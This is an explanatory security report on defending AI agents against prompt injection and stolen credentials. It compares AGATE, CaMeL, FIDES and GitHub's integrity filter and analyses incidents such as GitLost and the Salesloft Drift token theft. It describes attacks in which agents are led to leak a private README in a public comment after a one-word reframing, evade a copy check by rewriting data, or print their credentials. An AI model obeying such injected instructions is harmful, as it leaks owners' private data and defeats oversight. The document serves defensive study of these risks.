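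Other harms arise because an agent has more authority than the person whose text it follows. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing file. A user who could not write there asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name. The compiler overwrote the file, because the operating system checked the compiler's permission and not the user's. An agent that uses the company's permissions to act on a stranger's email is in the same position.

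*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks separately who authorised an action and where its data came from. An approval in AGATE covers one exact request, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. If the agent changes the recipient, it needs a new approval. Only the software that runs the agent can report that someone has given an approval, so the hidden line in the forged invoice, which claimed that the finance team had cleared the payment, would not count as an approval.

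### Forbidden results from permitted steps

An attacker can also spread a harmful act over several ordinary steps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into an internet address record. The agent is allowed to do both, but the value is a password for the server, and whoever controls the domain can now read it.

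*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. The agent needs both permissions for legitimate work, but together they let it email the database to an outsider. Checking each request only against a list of permitted tools can't prevent this.

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function that estimates how likely the next action is to violate it:

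*π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1*

*A* is the agent, *P* is the sequence of steps it has taken, *s* is the proposed action, and *Σ* is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. A list of permitted tools uses only *A* and the type of *s*.

One rule assigns a sensitivity level to each piece of data. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the rule scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the maximum possible level. Suppose the maximum is 4. If the agent has read only a public price list at level 0, an email scores 0. If it has also read customer records at level 3, the same email scores 0.75, and the company can have the monitor refuse it or ask for approval. The monitor only needs to store the highest level read so far, not every step.

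A reference monitor can apply history-based rules if it keeps a record of past actions. Basin et al. (2012) count history-based access-control policies among those a monitor can enforce. Kaptein and colleagues treat such rules as going beyond access control, but this is a difference in terminology, since they use "access control" for a simple access list.

The rule gives a harmless thank-you email the same score as an email full of customer data. It also misses a leak in which one agent reads the data and another sends it, unless the shared record connects the two. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. A company would have to determine what a score of 0.75 should mean.

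AGATE instead registers fragments of what the agent has read and searches for them in what the agent sends. This should let the thank-you email through, but copies are easy to disguise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent got past the check by rewriting the data. AGATE also refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

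1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan for it in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the extracted value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

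An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but cannot instruct the model that writes the plan. If the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a reminder, an attacker may still make the quarantined model extract the wrong address. Only a policy on where the address came from would stop the reminder from going to that address.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data rather than instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL's two-model design without policies. Normal policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, but no attacks succeeded in a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence. Separating the two models therefore roughly halved the success rate, and stopping the remaining attacks depended on the policies. According to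 the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real deployments.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls the reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. Results in *AutoDojo* (2026) suggest that the reduction varies a good deal. Across several models, agents protected by either CaMeL or another defence, DRIFT, completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of their tasks without attacks, and attacks on them succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. An unprotected agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of its tasks, but one set of attacks succeeded against it 50.4% of the time. Some of the low completion rates may reflect weak models, which fail many tasks even without a defence.

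Debenedetti and colleagues named the lack of formal verification as a limitation of CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, and only once the plan is running. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the plan's possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. One such rule is that neither the recipient nor the amount of a transfer may come from untrusted data. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model gets a description of it and can repair the plan.

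CaMeLoT can also check that something good eventually happens, for instance that every open incident ticket is later closed. Schneider's limit doesn't apply because it concerns mechanisms that observe a single run, whereas CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject safe plans. A plan that passes the check can also fail when it runs. For example, the invoice company could require every plan to end in a payment request or a note to the finance team, but hidden text might still cause the quarantined model to report wrongly that an email contains no invoice.

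### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to apply their label rules with fewer refusals. The planning model sees trusted data directly, but FIDES replaces untrusted data with a variable name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. This keeps the model's integrity level high, so it can still take consequential actions.

When the plan depends on the contents of the hidden data, FIDES can query a quarantined model and restrict its answer to a fixed set of options. An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of an attacker's influence, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. A policy can accept an answer this limited even though it came from untrusted text.

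The invoice agent can use this to make payments. The quarantined model picks which of 16 open orders an invoice refers to. The agent then requests payment of the amount in the order record to the account on the supplier list. A forged invoice can affect only the choice of order, which is at most four bits of information. It could make the company pay for goods too early, but the money would still go to a real supplier.

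If the labels and policies are correct, FIDES guarantees that no tool call violates the policy and that secret data does not flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when the agent was not under attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
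|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple average of task completion rates across the four settings falls from 84.3% for the unprotected agent to 41.9% under the rules, and FIDES raises it to 50.0%. After Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases, they found that attackers succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and never against either agent with rules, so the security comes from the rules, and FIDES recovers some of the lost task completion.

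Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also follows the rules, or 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model. They also report a 6.3% loss against a basic agent when both use o1, but they measured this with the policy checks switched off, so it doesn't reflect the full loss from protection.

The perfect security result also depends on the labels. For the test, Costa and colleagues gave an "untrusted" label to every data field that an AgentDojo attack used. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that they assume labels are available, and that the list of readers they infer from an email's addresses may be incomplete.

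Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), data from unlabelled tools counts as trusted and public. If the invoice company forgot to label its mailbox tool, a forged email would count as trusted, like the company's own order records. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would extend default-deny to labels.

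### Do strict flow rules make agents useless?

Critics can point out that the ordinary agent in the Slack tests completed 93.3% of tasks without the rules and 20.0% with them. Long runs are especially prone to this drop. In Microsoft's release, once untrusted text enters the model's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the text.

Some evidence suggests that better planning reduces the number of tasks agents fail under these rules. In the travel tests, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well fail fewer tasks. A company can also apply the rules only where they matter. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calls for agents that have no privileged tools, since the worst such an agent can do is give a wrong answer. The monitor can also ask a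 human to approve an action instead of refusing it, although the outcome then depends on the approver.

Some tasks will remain blocked even with better models. Costa and colleagues found that in 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks, the right next step depended on what the agent read. FIDES can handle some of these tasks with restricted answers, although the tests did not use that feature. But several banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it. If the file is untrusted, the rule forbids this, and the task can go ahead only if someone decides to trust the file.

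The objection is therefore serious for a general assistant that people expect to act on whatever it finds. It is much weaker for the invoice agent, which follows the same steps for every invoice and needs only a few facts from each email.

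## What does GitHub's filter for repository agents protect against, and what does it leave open?

An agent that works in a public code repository can't follow fixed steps like the invoice agent's, because much of its job is reading what strangers write. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, therefore restricts whose text such an agent may read.

A repository holds the code of one project. In a public repository, anyone can open an issue to report a problem, comment on it, or propose a change to the code in a pull request. The maintainers, who run the project, decide which changes to merge into the main version. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds an agent to this process. A maintainer writes the agent's instructions in plain language and adds a block of settings, and an event such as a new issue starts a run. The agent might sort issues, update documentation or propose a fix. GitHub's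 *Under the hood* (2026) acknowledges that such agents must read untrusted text and make decisions as they run. GitHub (2026) released the product as a public preview in June, with the filter as one of several safeguards.

### How the filter rates what an agent reads

The agent reads issues, comments and code changes through tool calls, and these pass through a program that GitHub calls the MCP gateway. The gateway works out an integrity level for each item that comes back. It removes any item below a minimum level before the model sees it, and records the removal in a log. GitHub's reference page gives five levels, from most to least trusted:

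| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests, and all changes in the history of the main version, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Content from the repository's owner, members of its organisation and collaborators; pull requests on public repositories that do not come from an outside copy of the code; everything in private repositories; recognised bots; users on a trusted list |
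| unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | Content from users with no connection to the project |
| blocked | Content from users on a block list |

Maintainers can set the minimum to any level except "blocked". If the minimum is "approved", the agent sees only approved and merged items. Blocked items stay hidden even if the minimum is "none".

The right minimum depends on what the agent does. GitHub recommends "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "none" for spam detection, where the agent has to see the spam. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to running agents on a busy repository, uses "unapproved" for an agent that sorts incoming issues, because the agent would be of little use if it saw only what the maintainers wrote.

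If a workflow on a public repository sets no minimum, GitHub applies "approved" when the workflow runs. Private repositories get no automatic minimum, and setting "approved" there would change little because everything in a private repository already counts as approved. A company that gives outside contractors access to a private repository therefore can't use this setting to hide the contractors' comments from the agent while still showing it employees' comments.

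Maintainers can also change the level of individual items. They can list trusted and blocked users, and they can choose labels, the short tags that people attach to issues and pull requests, that approve or refuse an item. The gateway starts from a base level, which depends on the author's relationship to the project, whether the item is merged, and whether the repository is private. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

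1. If the author is on the block list, the level is "blocked".
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level rises to "approved", unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level rises to "approved", unless it is already higher.
5. In all other cases, the item keeps its base level.

An optional feature lets maintainers approve an item with a thumbs-up or a heart and demote it with a thumbs-down. By default, only reactions from accounts at "approved" or above count. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, written by the group that built the filter, lists rules for these reactions but not for refusal labels. The reference page lists rules for refusal labels but not for reactions, so it is unclear from the two lists what happens to an issue that has both a refusal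 label and a maintainer's thumbs-up. A team that uses both features would have to test that case.

The filter labels data, as FIDES does. A component called the guard tags each item using GitHub-specific rules, such as what counts as a collaborator or a merged change. The reference monitor only compares sets of tags, so it stays small and GitHub can add other data sources without changing it. The guard is also part of the trusted base, because the monitor relies on its tags.

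### Six items at a minimum of "approved"

Suppose a public repository uses the "approved" minimum and its agent requests six items. The trusted user in the last row is a contractor whom GitHub would otherwise classify as a contributor.

| Item | Base level | Deciding rule | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer's issue | none | Base level | none | No |
| The same issue with an approval label | none | Approval label | approved | Yes |
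| A comment from a maintainer's stolen account | approved | Base level | approved | Yes |
| An outsider's merged change that contains hidden instructions | merged | Base level | merged | Yes |
| A blocked user's issue with an approval label | none | Block list | blocked | No |
| A trusted user's issue with a refusal label | unapproved | Refusal label | none | No |

The filter is meant to remove the first, fifth and sixth items. It does so without judging their contents, so clever phrasing doesn't help the attacker, but it also removes the newcomer's issue if it is an honest bug report. The last two rows show that, because of the order of the rules, a maintainer can't undo a block by approving an issue without noticing its author, and a refusal label works even against someone the project normally trusts.

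GitHub also intends the labelled issue to pass the filter. The label is the maintainer's endorsement, but the filter can't check how carefully the maintainer read the issue before adding it. Any hidden instructions the maintainer missed reach the agent, which remains an open risk.

The documented rule also checks only whether the label is present, not who added it. GitHub Next describes a maintainer adding the label by hand, but software can add labels too. The issue-sorting agent in GitHub's guide reads text from contributors and applies labels. If it is allowed to apply the approval label, a contributor could write an issue that causes the agent to do so, and a second agent that changes code would then accept the issue as trusted. Maintainers have to ensure that no agent that reads untrusted text can apply approval labels. An issue's author can also edit it after a maintainer has labelled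 it, and none of the documented rules lowers the issue's trust level after an edit.

The comment from the stolen account passes because the filter treats whoever uses an account as its owner. GitHub Next says that malicious comments from a compromised maintainer account would still count as "approved". Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports a campaign in November that used 4,837 compromised accounts. Maintainers can add a stolen account to the block list, and an organisation can do so for all its workflows at once through a shared variable, but only after someone has noticed the theft.

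Even then, comments from a blocked account can reach the agent. Some workflows run ordinary scripts before the agent starts, for example to collect recent comments. When these scripts fetch content through GitHub's command-line tool, GitHub filters it by minimum level and repository but doesn't apply the block list, the trusted list or the labels. Comments from a blocked maintainer's account still have a base level of "approved", so a script could collect them and pass them to the agent. A script could also pass on a member's issue despite its refusal label.

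The merged change is the hardest of the six to deal with because it already has the highest level, so no minimum excludes it. GitHub Next recommends "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, because the agent then sees only content that has been through review. This is sensible because an attacker has to get past a person first. But maintainers review a change mainly to see whether the code works, and a sentence addressed to an agent in a comment or documentation file does not affect that. Some projects also merge changes with little review. The level records the maintainers' decision to merge, so a change merged by mistake gets the same level as any other merged change.

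### What GitHub says the filter cannot do

GitHub Next also states that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another. Everything in a private repository is at least "approved", so a private file usually has a high integrity level and the filter passes it to any agent with permission to read it.

The secrecy rule for writing would fit this case because it would stop an agent that had read a private file from posting in a public issue. The gateway already tags data with the private repository it came from, but GitHub does not yet use these tags to block anything. GitHub describes enforcement as future work, along with extending the controls to services such as Slack and Jira.

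The wider threat model in GitHub's *Security Architecture* covers an attacker who takes over the agent's container, the isolated environment where the agent runs, and makes the container do anything its permissions allow. The attacker might try to corrupt other components, communicate over unintended channels, misuse permitted ones or confuse the software that controls the workflow.

The guarantees depend on more than the filter. GitHub also trusts the hardware, the operating system's kernel, the software that runs the containers, and three privileged components: a network firewall, a proxy that handles traffic to the model, and the gateway. It trusts the workflow's settings and the compiler that turns them into a runnable workflow. Access tokens, the digital keys that determine what the agent can read, come from outside the system. GitHub warns that overly permissive settings can cause security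 violations, and that its later checks do not make up for a token with too many permissions. The customer is therefore responsible for choosing a token with narrow permissions.

GitHub places covert channels out of scope, along with side channels, which reveal information by accident, such as through how long a task takes. A hijacked agent could therefore encode a short secret in the labels it puts on public issues, as the invoice agent could in its payment times. A customer whose agent handles such secrets has to record this as an open risk.

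### What the other layers still limit

Suppose the malicious comment from the stolen account reaches the agent and the agent obeys it completely. Three other layers limit the damage:

- The firewall allows connections only to listed domains, so the agent can't simply send data to the attacker's server.
- The sandbox isolates the agent from the rest of the machine. By default, the agent has read-only permissions on GitHub, and the proxy can hold the keys to the model service so that the agent never has them.
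- The agent can't write to GitHub directly. It places its requests in a buffer, and after it finishes, a separate job applies only the kinds of output that the workflow's author declared.

Software first checks the buffered requests. It can limit their number, remove recognisable secrets such as access tokens, and strip links to unlisted domains. A second AI agent then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the whole batch. GitHub uses the same AI engine for this check as for the workflow, with a different prompt, so an attacker who can deceive the first agent may also deceive the second. The declared list of outputs is a firmer limit because it applies regardless of what either model does.

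The remaining harm depends on which outputs the workflow declares. If it declares only comments, a hijacked agent can post false information or repeat something it has read, but it can't change code. If it also declares pull requests, the agent can propose a malicious change, and a second agent or a human reviewer has to catch it.

These limits apply to the default setup. GitHub's FAQ warns that workflow authors can also grant the agent direct write permissions or add custom jobs, and the list of declared outputs does not constrain either. Authors can also tighten the setup, for instance by requiring a named person's approval before the output job runs. GitHub enforces that requirement where the agent cannot change it.

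None of these layers stops an agent from publishing private text through an output it is allowed to use. Noma Security, which researches attacks on AI systems, demonstrated this in a test it published as GitLost on 7 July 2026.

### The GitLost test

Noma tested an agent that started whenever someone assigned an issue. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read other public and private repositories in the same organisation.

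Noma's researchers opened an issue in the public repository and made it look like a routine request from a sales executive. The issue contained instructions for the agent to fetch the README from a private repository. The agent did so and posted the file's contents in a comment that anyone could read. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so no outside organisation lost data.

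The attacker needed neither a password nor access to the private repository. But the workflow started only when someone assigned the issue, which outsiders normally cannot do on GitHub, so the attacker would have to wait for a maintainer or an automatic rule to assign it. A maintainer might do this to get the issue dealt with, without meaning to vouch for its contents.

The model refused the instruction when the researchers gave it alone, but complied after they changed the framing by a single word. The firewall did not block the data, because it left through GitHub. The workflow allowed the comment as an output, and the text of a README does not look like a password or a token. The reports by InfoQ and Expert Insights do not mention whether the second AI agent checked the comment.

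SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents GitLost as a flaw in the product, whereas Expert Insights puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions. The permissions mattered because, according to GitHub's FAQ, an agent can read other repositories only if someone configures the workflow with a personal access token that covers them. Without that token, the agent would have had no private file to publish, even if it had followed all of the attacker's instructions.

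But GitHub supports agents that work across repositories, so a customer could end up with this configuration by using the product as intended. The sample settings in GitHub's guide could also mislead customers. They limit the agent to the organisation's repositories, which keeps it out of other people's projects but still lets it read the organisation's private repositories if the token covers them. That limit would not have prevented GitLost, but either restricting the agent to the one public repository or giving it a token without private access would have.

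### Was the default minimum active?

If the "approved" minimum was active in Noma's test and should have removed the issue, GitLost exposed a failure in a control that GitHub says works. If the minimum was lower, or the issue reached the agent by a route the filter doesn't cover, the filter could not have stopped GitLost.

InfoQ and Expert Insights describe the trigger, permissions and comment tool of the workflow Noma tested, but not its minimum level. The repository was public, so GitHub's automatic "approved" minimum would normally apply. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* described that default by late April 2026. Noma informed GitHub before publishing in July, so the test took place earlier, possibly before the default existed. The workflow's author may also have lowered the minimum, as GitHub suggests for agents that sort issues from the public.

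Noma presents the attacker as an outsider, but Noma owned the repositories. If its researchers opened the issue from an account that belonged to the organisation, the issue's level would have been "approved" and the filter would have passed it, as designed.

The filter may not have covered the issue, depending on how the issue reached the model. According to GitHub's reference page, the filter acts on what tool calls return. The text of the event that starts a workflow can instead reach the agent through a separate stage, described on GitHub's architecture page. That stage converts markup, removes links to untrusted domains and shortens very long texts, but it would not remove an instruction in ordinary English. If the agent received the issue this way, even an active minimum of "approved" might have made no difference. However, GitHub's guide states that the filter removes untrusted content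 before the agent's context is assembled, which would seem to include the triggering issue.

This uncertainty also affects the first row of the six-item table. The filter removes a newcomer's issue when the agent looks it up, but the same issue might still reach the agent as the event that started the run. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a default that partly guards against this by letting only people with write permission or higher start a workflow. This prevents a newcomer from starting one by opening an issue, but a maintainer can still start one by assigning that issue.

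Noma published the test issue and a record of the run, according to Expert Insights. The compiled workflow would show whether its author had set a minimum, and the gateway's log would show whether the filter removed anything. Together with the account's relationship to the organisation, the two would probably explain what happened.

### Had GitHub documented the flaw?

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not documented the flaw. When the article appeared, GitHub had not added Noma's proposed note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not respond to The Register, another news outlet.

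The claim is too broad if it means that GitHub concealed the underlying limit. By 19 June, more than two weeks before Noma published, GitHub Next had explicitly stated in its online account that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks across repositories. GitLost later demonstrated that risk.

The claim is fairer if it concerns the specific warning. A maintainer who reads that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos" does not learn which combination of settings is dangerous. In this case, the dangerous combination was an agent that reads issues from the public, holds a token for private repositories and can comment in public. The late May version of GitHub's reference page for the filter, where a maintainer would look up the settings, contained neither the warning about leaks nor the one about stolen accounts.

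GitHub has since made a stronger claim on the product's front page, which stated in late November 2026 that six layers of security "prevent agents from leaking private data". The layers are settings checks, a sandbox, credential isolation, integrity filtering, threat detection and output controls. None of them is the secrecy rule that GitHub Next described as future work. A note further down the page says that this is the default security model and that custom steps and integrations need separate review.

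A diagram on the same page defines private data as "secrets and credentials", which does not cover the README in Noma's test. GitHub's claim may hold under that narrow definition, but a company whose most valuable private data is its source code could easily read the claim as a promise to protect that code.

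## What remains when an account or credential is compromised?

GitHub's filter lets through a comment from a maintainer's stolen account because the account is genuine. No access-control policy avoids this problem entirely. Anderson noted that the reference monitor relies on a separate mechanism to identify users, so it gives a thief who signs in the same access as the account's owner.

Programs sign in too, usually with a token, a string of characters that a service issues and accepts in place of a password. OAuth, a common standard for issuing tokens, lets a user give one application access to data in another without sharing a password. Many services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a copy works as well as the original. An application may also have its own longer-lived secret that it uses to obtain new tokens. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse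 exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for such secrets and then used them to act as the applications inside the victims' systems.

A policy can check more than the account name, such as whether an approver is signing in from a known laptop. Refusing unknown laptops would stop many attackers, but not malicious software on the approver's own laptop. Limits on individual actions are more dependable because they apply to an attacker as much as to the account's owner. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. How much limits on actions help depends on whose account the attacker has.

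### Five accounts an attacker might take

At the invoice company, an attacker could go after any of these:

| What the attacker takes | What the attacker gains | Which rules still bind | What ends the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account of a finance employee who instructs the agent | Direct orders to the agent, with no need for hidden text | The whole policy | Disabling the account, ending its sessions and stopping the tasks it started |
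| The account of a purchasing employee who writes the order records | False orders that the agent treats as genuine | Payment only to listed accounts; the daily limit | The same steps, and deleting the false orders |
| An approver's account | New bank accounts on the supplier list | The daily limit | The same steps, and removing the new list entries |
| The account of the administrator who writes the policy | The power to change any rule | Only limits outside the administrator's control, such as the bank's | The same steps, restoring the policy, and removing any accounts or keys the attacker created |
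| The agent's own key to the payment service | Payments without the agent or the monitor | Only limits that the bank or the key itself imposes | Revoking the key and cancelling payments still in progress |

Stealing the account of someone who instructs an agent gives an attacker extra access if the agent can reach more than that person can. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that, over six months of tests, the company's red team found several agents that held individual users' credentials but would respond to any authorised user of the internal network. An attacker with the most junior account on that network could therefore use someone else's credentials through the agent. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested, so the finding doesn't show how common the mistake is. The company recommends limiting each agent to named users and matching the agent's permissions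 to those of whoever is instructing it. A stolen account would then give an attacker no more access through the agent than the account already had.

An author's account is useful to an attacker only where the system trusts authors. The invoice agent treats all email as untrusted, so someone who breaks into the packaging supplier's mailbox faces the same rules as a stranger, although their emails will look more convincing. Systems that host code tend to trust authors much more. Forgejo, an open-source program for hosting repositories, requires approval before automated jobs run on a pull request from someone with only read access, but not from someone with write access. An attacker who steals an account with write access can therefore run jobs without approval.

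Damage can also continue after the compromised account is disabled. In November 2026, the password manager company 1Password found that an attacker had used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to its backend services. The code downloaded customers' names and email addresses, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). 1Password disabled the account, but it also had to revoke a stolen token, remove access that the attacker had set up and replace internal credentials that might have leaked. The company says the attacker never reached the contents of customers' password vaults. It also says it does not have customers' passwords or secret keys, and if that is true, no employee's account could have exposed them.

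SAP, the German software company, may have suffered a similar attack. The media reported that attackers used employees' tokens to copy and alter its code on GitHub. SAP has confirmed a security incident but not those reports (Rojas, 2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*).

OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. The invoice company would probably say that its agent can file a request for a new bank account, which an approver then decides on. But once an attacker has the approver's account, that decision is no longer independent. The next barrier is the daily limit, which allows €50,000 a day until someone removes the false entry from the supplier list.

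An attacker who controls an administrator's account can remove access barriers or do great damage with functions that already exist. UC Today's *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* reports that attackers wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, a medical technology company, on 11 March 2026. They used Microsoft Intune, a console for managing a company's computers and phones, which is designed to allow wiping, for instance when an employee loses a laptop. The attackers would have needed high-level privileges, and researchers consider a stolen credential a likely way of getting them, though nobody had established this.

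People who aren't administrators can still have an administrator's power. GitHub used to run an automated workflow exactly as the file in the triggering change described it, so anyone who could edit that file could rewrite the workflow. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a preview of central rules on who and what may trigger a workflow (GitHub, 2026). GitHub checks these rules before the workflow runs, so an attacker can't bypass them by editing the file.

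An attacker who has the agent's key to the payment service can send requests from any computer, bypassing both the agent and the monitor. This violates the payment guarantee's assumption that no payment can reach the bank by another route. OpenAI advises enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect they are meant to control. The €50,000 limit still holds if the bank enforces it too, but if only the monitor does, the attacker can empty the company's bank account.

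NVIDIA's testers could often get an agent to print its credentials in the chat, even when network controls blocked sending data out directly. The company therefore recommends storing secrets where neither the model nor the commands it runs can read them.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

The largest documented theft of this kind involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held tokens for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what happened from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025.

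The attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce directly. They counted the records of each type, exported large volumes and searched the exports for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. They then deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Nothing in Google's report suggests that they had to deceive the chat agent, so a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them.

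Google analyst Austin Larsen said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Salesforce spoke of a small number of customers. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because Larsen counted organisations that might have been affected and Salesforce has many customers. Larsen's colleague Tyler McLellan said the number was so high because one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

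Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google said the attacks then stopped. But Drift also connected to other services. By 28 August, Larsen and colleagues had confirmed that on 9 August the attackers had used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

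Revocation could not recover the exported data or invalidate the passwords the attackers had found in it. Each customer had to look for those and replace them. When CyberScoop reported the theft, Google's investigators had not seen anyone use the passwords.

The attackers used genuine tokens, but they connected through rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would probably have refused those connections.

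### Token lifetime and detection time

A stolen credential works until it expires or until someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

*T = min(L, D + R)*

*L* is the time left before the credential expires, *D* is the time from the theft to its detection, and *R* is the time from detection until revocation takes effect everywhere. *R* can be longer than expected. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent's task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, so whoever responds to the theft has to both stop the task and revoke the credential.

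*L* is also easy to underestimate. Many services issue an access token that lasts about an hour and a refresh token that can obtain new access tokens for weeks or months. If the thief has the refresh token, *L* is that token's lifetime, and the one-hour limit gives no protection.

If the bank enforces a limit of *c* euros per calendar day, the most that a thief can take is

*H ≤ c × (⌈T⌉ + 1)*

where *T* is in days and ⌈T⌉ means *T* rounded up to a whole number. The extra day is there because a theft can start late on one day and continue into the next. For the invoice company, *c* is €50,000.

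| What the thief has | How long it works | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| An access token that expires after an hour | 1 hour | €100,000 |
| A refresh token that lasts 90 days, revoked after three days | 3 days | €200,000 |
| The same refresh token, and nobody notices | 90 days | €4.55 million |

Even with the one-hour token, an attacker can use up two days' allowance if the hour includes midnight. A limit on any 24-hour period would halve that loss. Faster detection reduces the loss in the first row only if it takes less than an hour, but in the other two rows the loss depends almost entirely on how quickly the compromise is detected.

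The bound applies to money, but an attacker can take data as fast as the service will send it. ARTEX is an attack tool that uses AI agents to plan and carry out break-ins. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft in which such an agent went from searching GitHub for secrets to stealing data in five minutes. Google saw attackers use a tool of this type to get from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. A one-hour token would have lasted long enough for both attacks.

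Short credential lifetimes help more when a thief doesn't use the credential immediately. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's alert, says that the attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. If they took them during that period, at least five weeks passed before the August attacks. Credentials that expired after 30 days and couldn't be renewed would have been useless by then.

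### Permissions, approvals and spending limits

Narrow permissions reduce the blast radius, which is the most harm an attacker could do with full control of an account or agent. The thieves who used Drift's email tokens could read only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. By contrast, The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one employee at Vercel, which hosts websites, had signed up for an AI office tool from Context.ai with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. An attacker then appears to have used a token stolen from Context.ai to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro dates the intrusion to March 2026 and Vercel's public notice to 19 April.

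An attacker who takes over an account with narrow permissions can still reach everything those permissions cover. The permissions can also give more access than they appear to. For example, an attacker who can only read support cases can use any password that a customer has pasted into one.

Fresh authentication requires people to prove who they are again when they approve something important. The approver who typed her password into a fake sign-in page would have been safer with a hardware key, because the key checks the site's address and won't respond to an imitation. A thief with a copied token would also fail this check. However, malicious software on the approver's laptop could wait until she uses the key and then submit a different request from the one on her screen.

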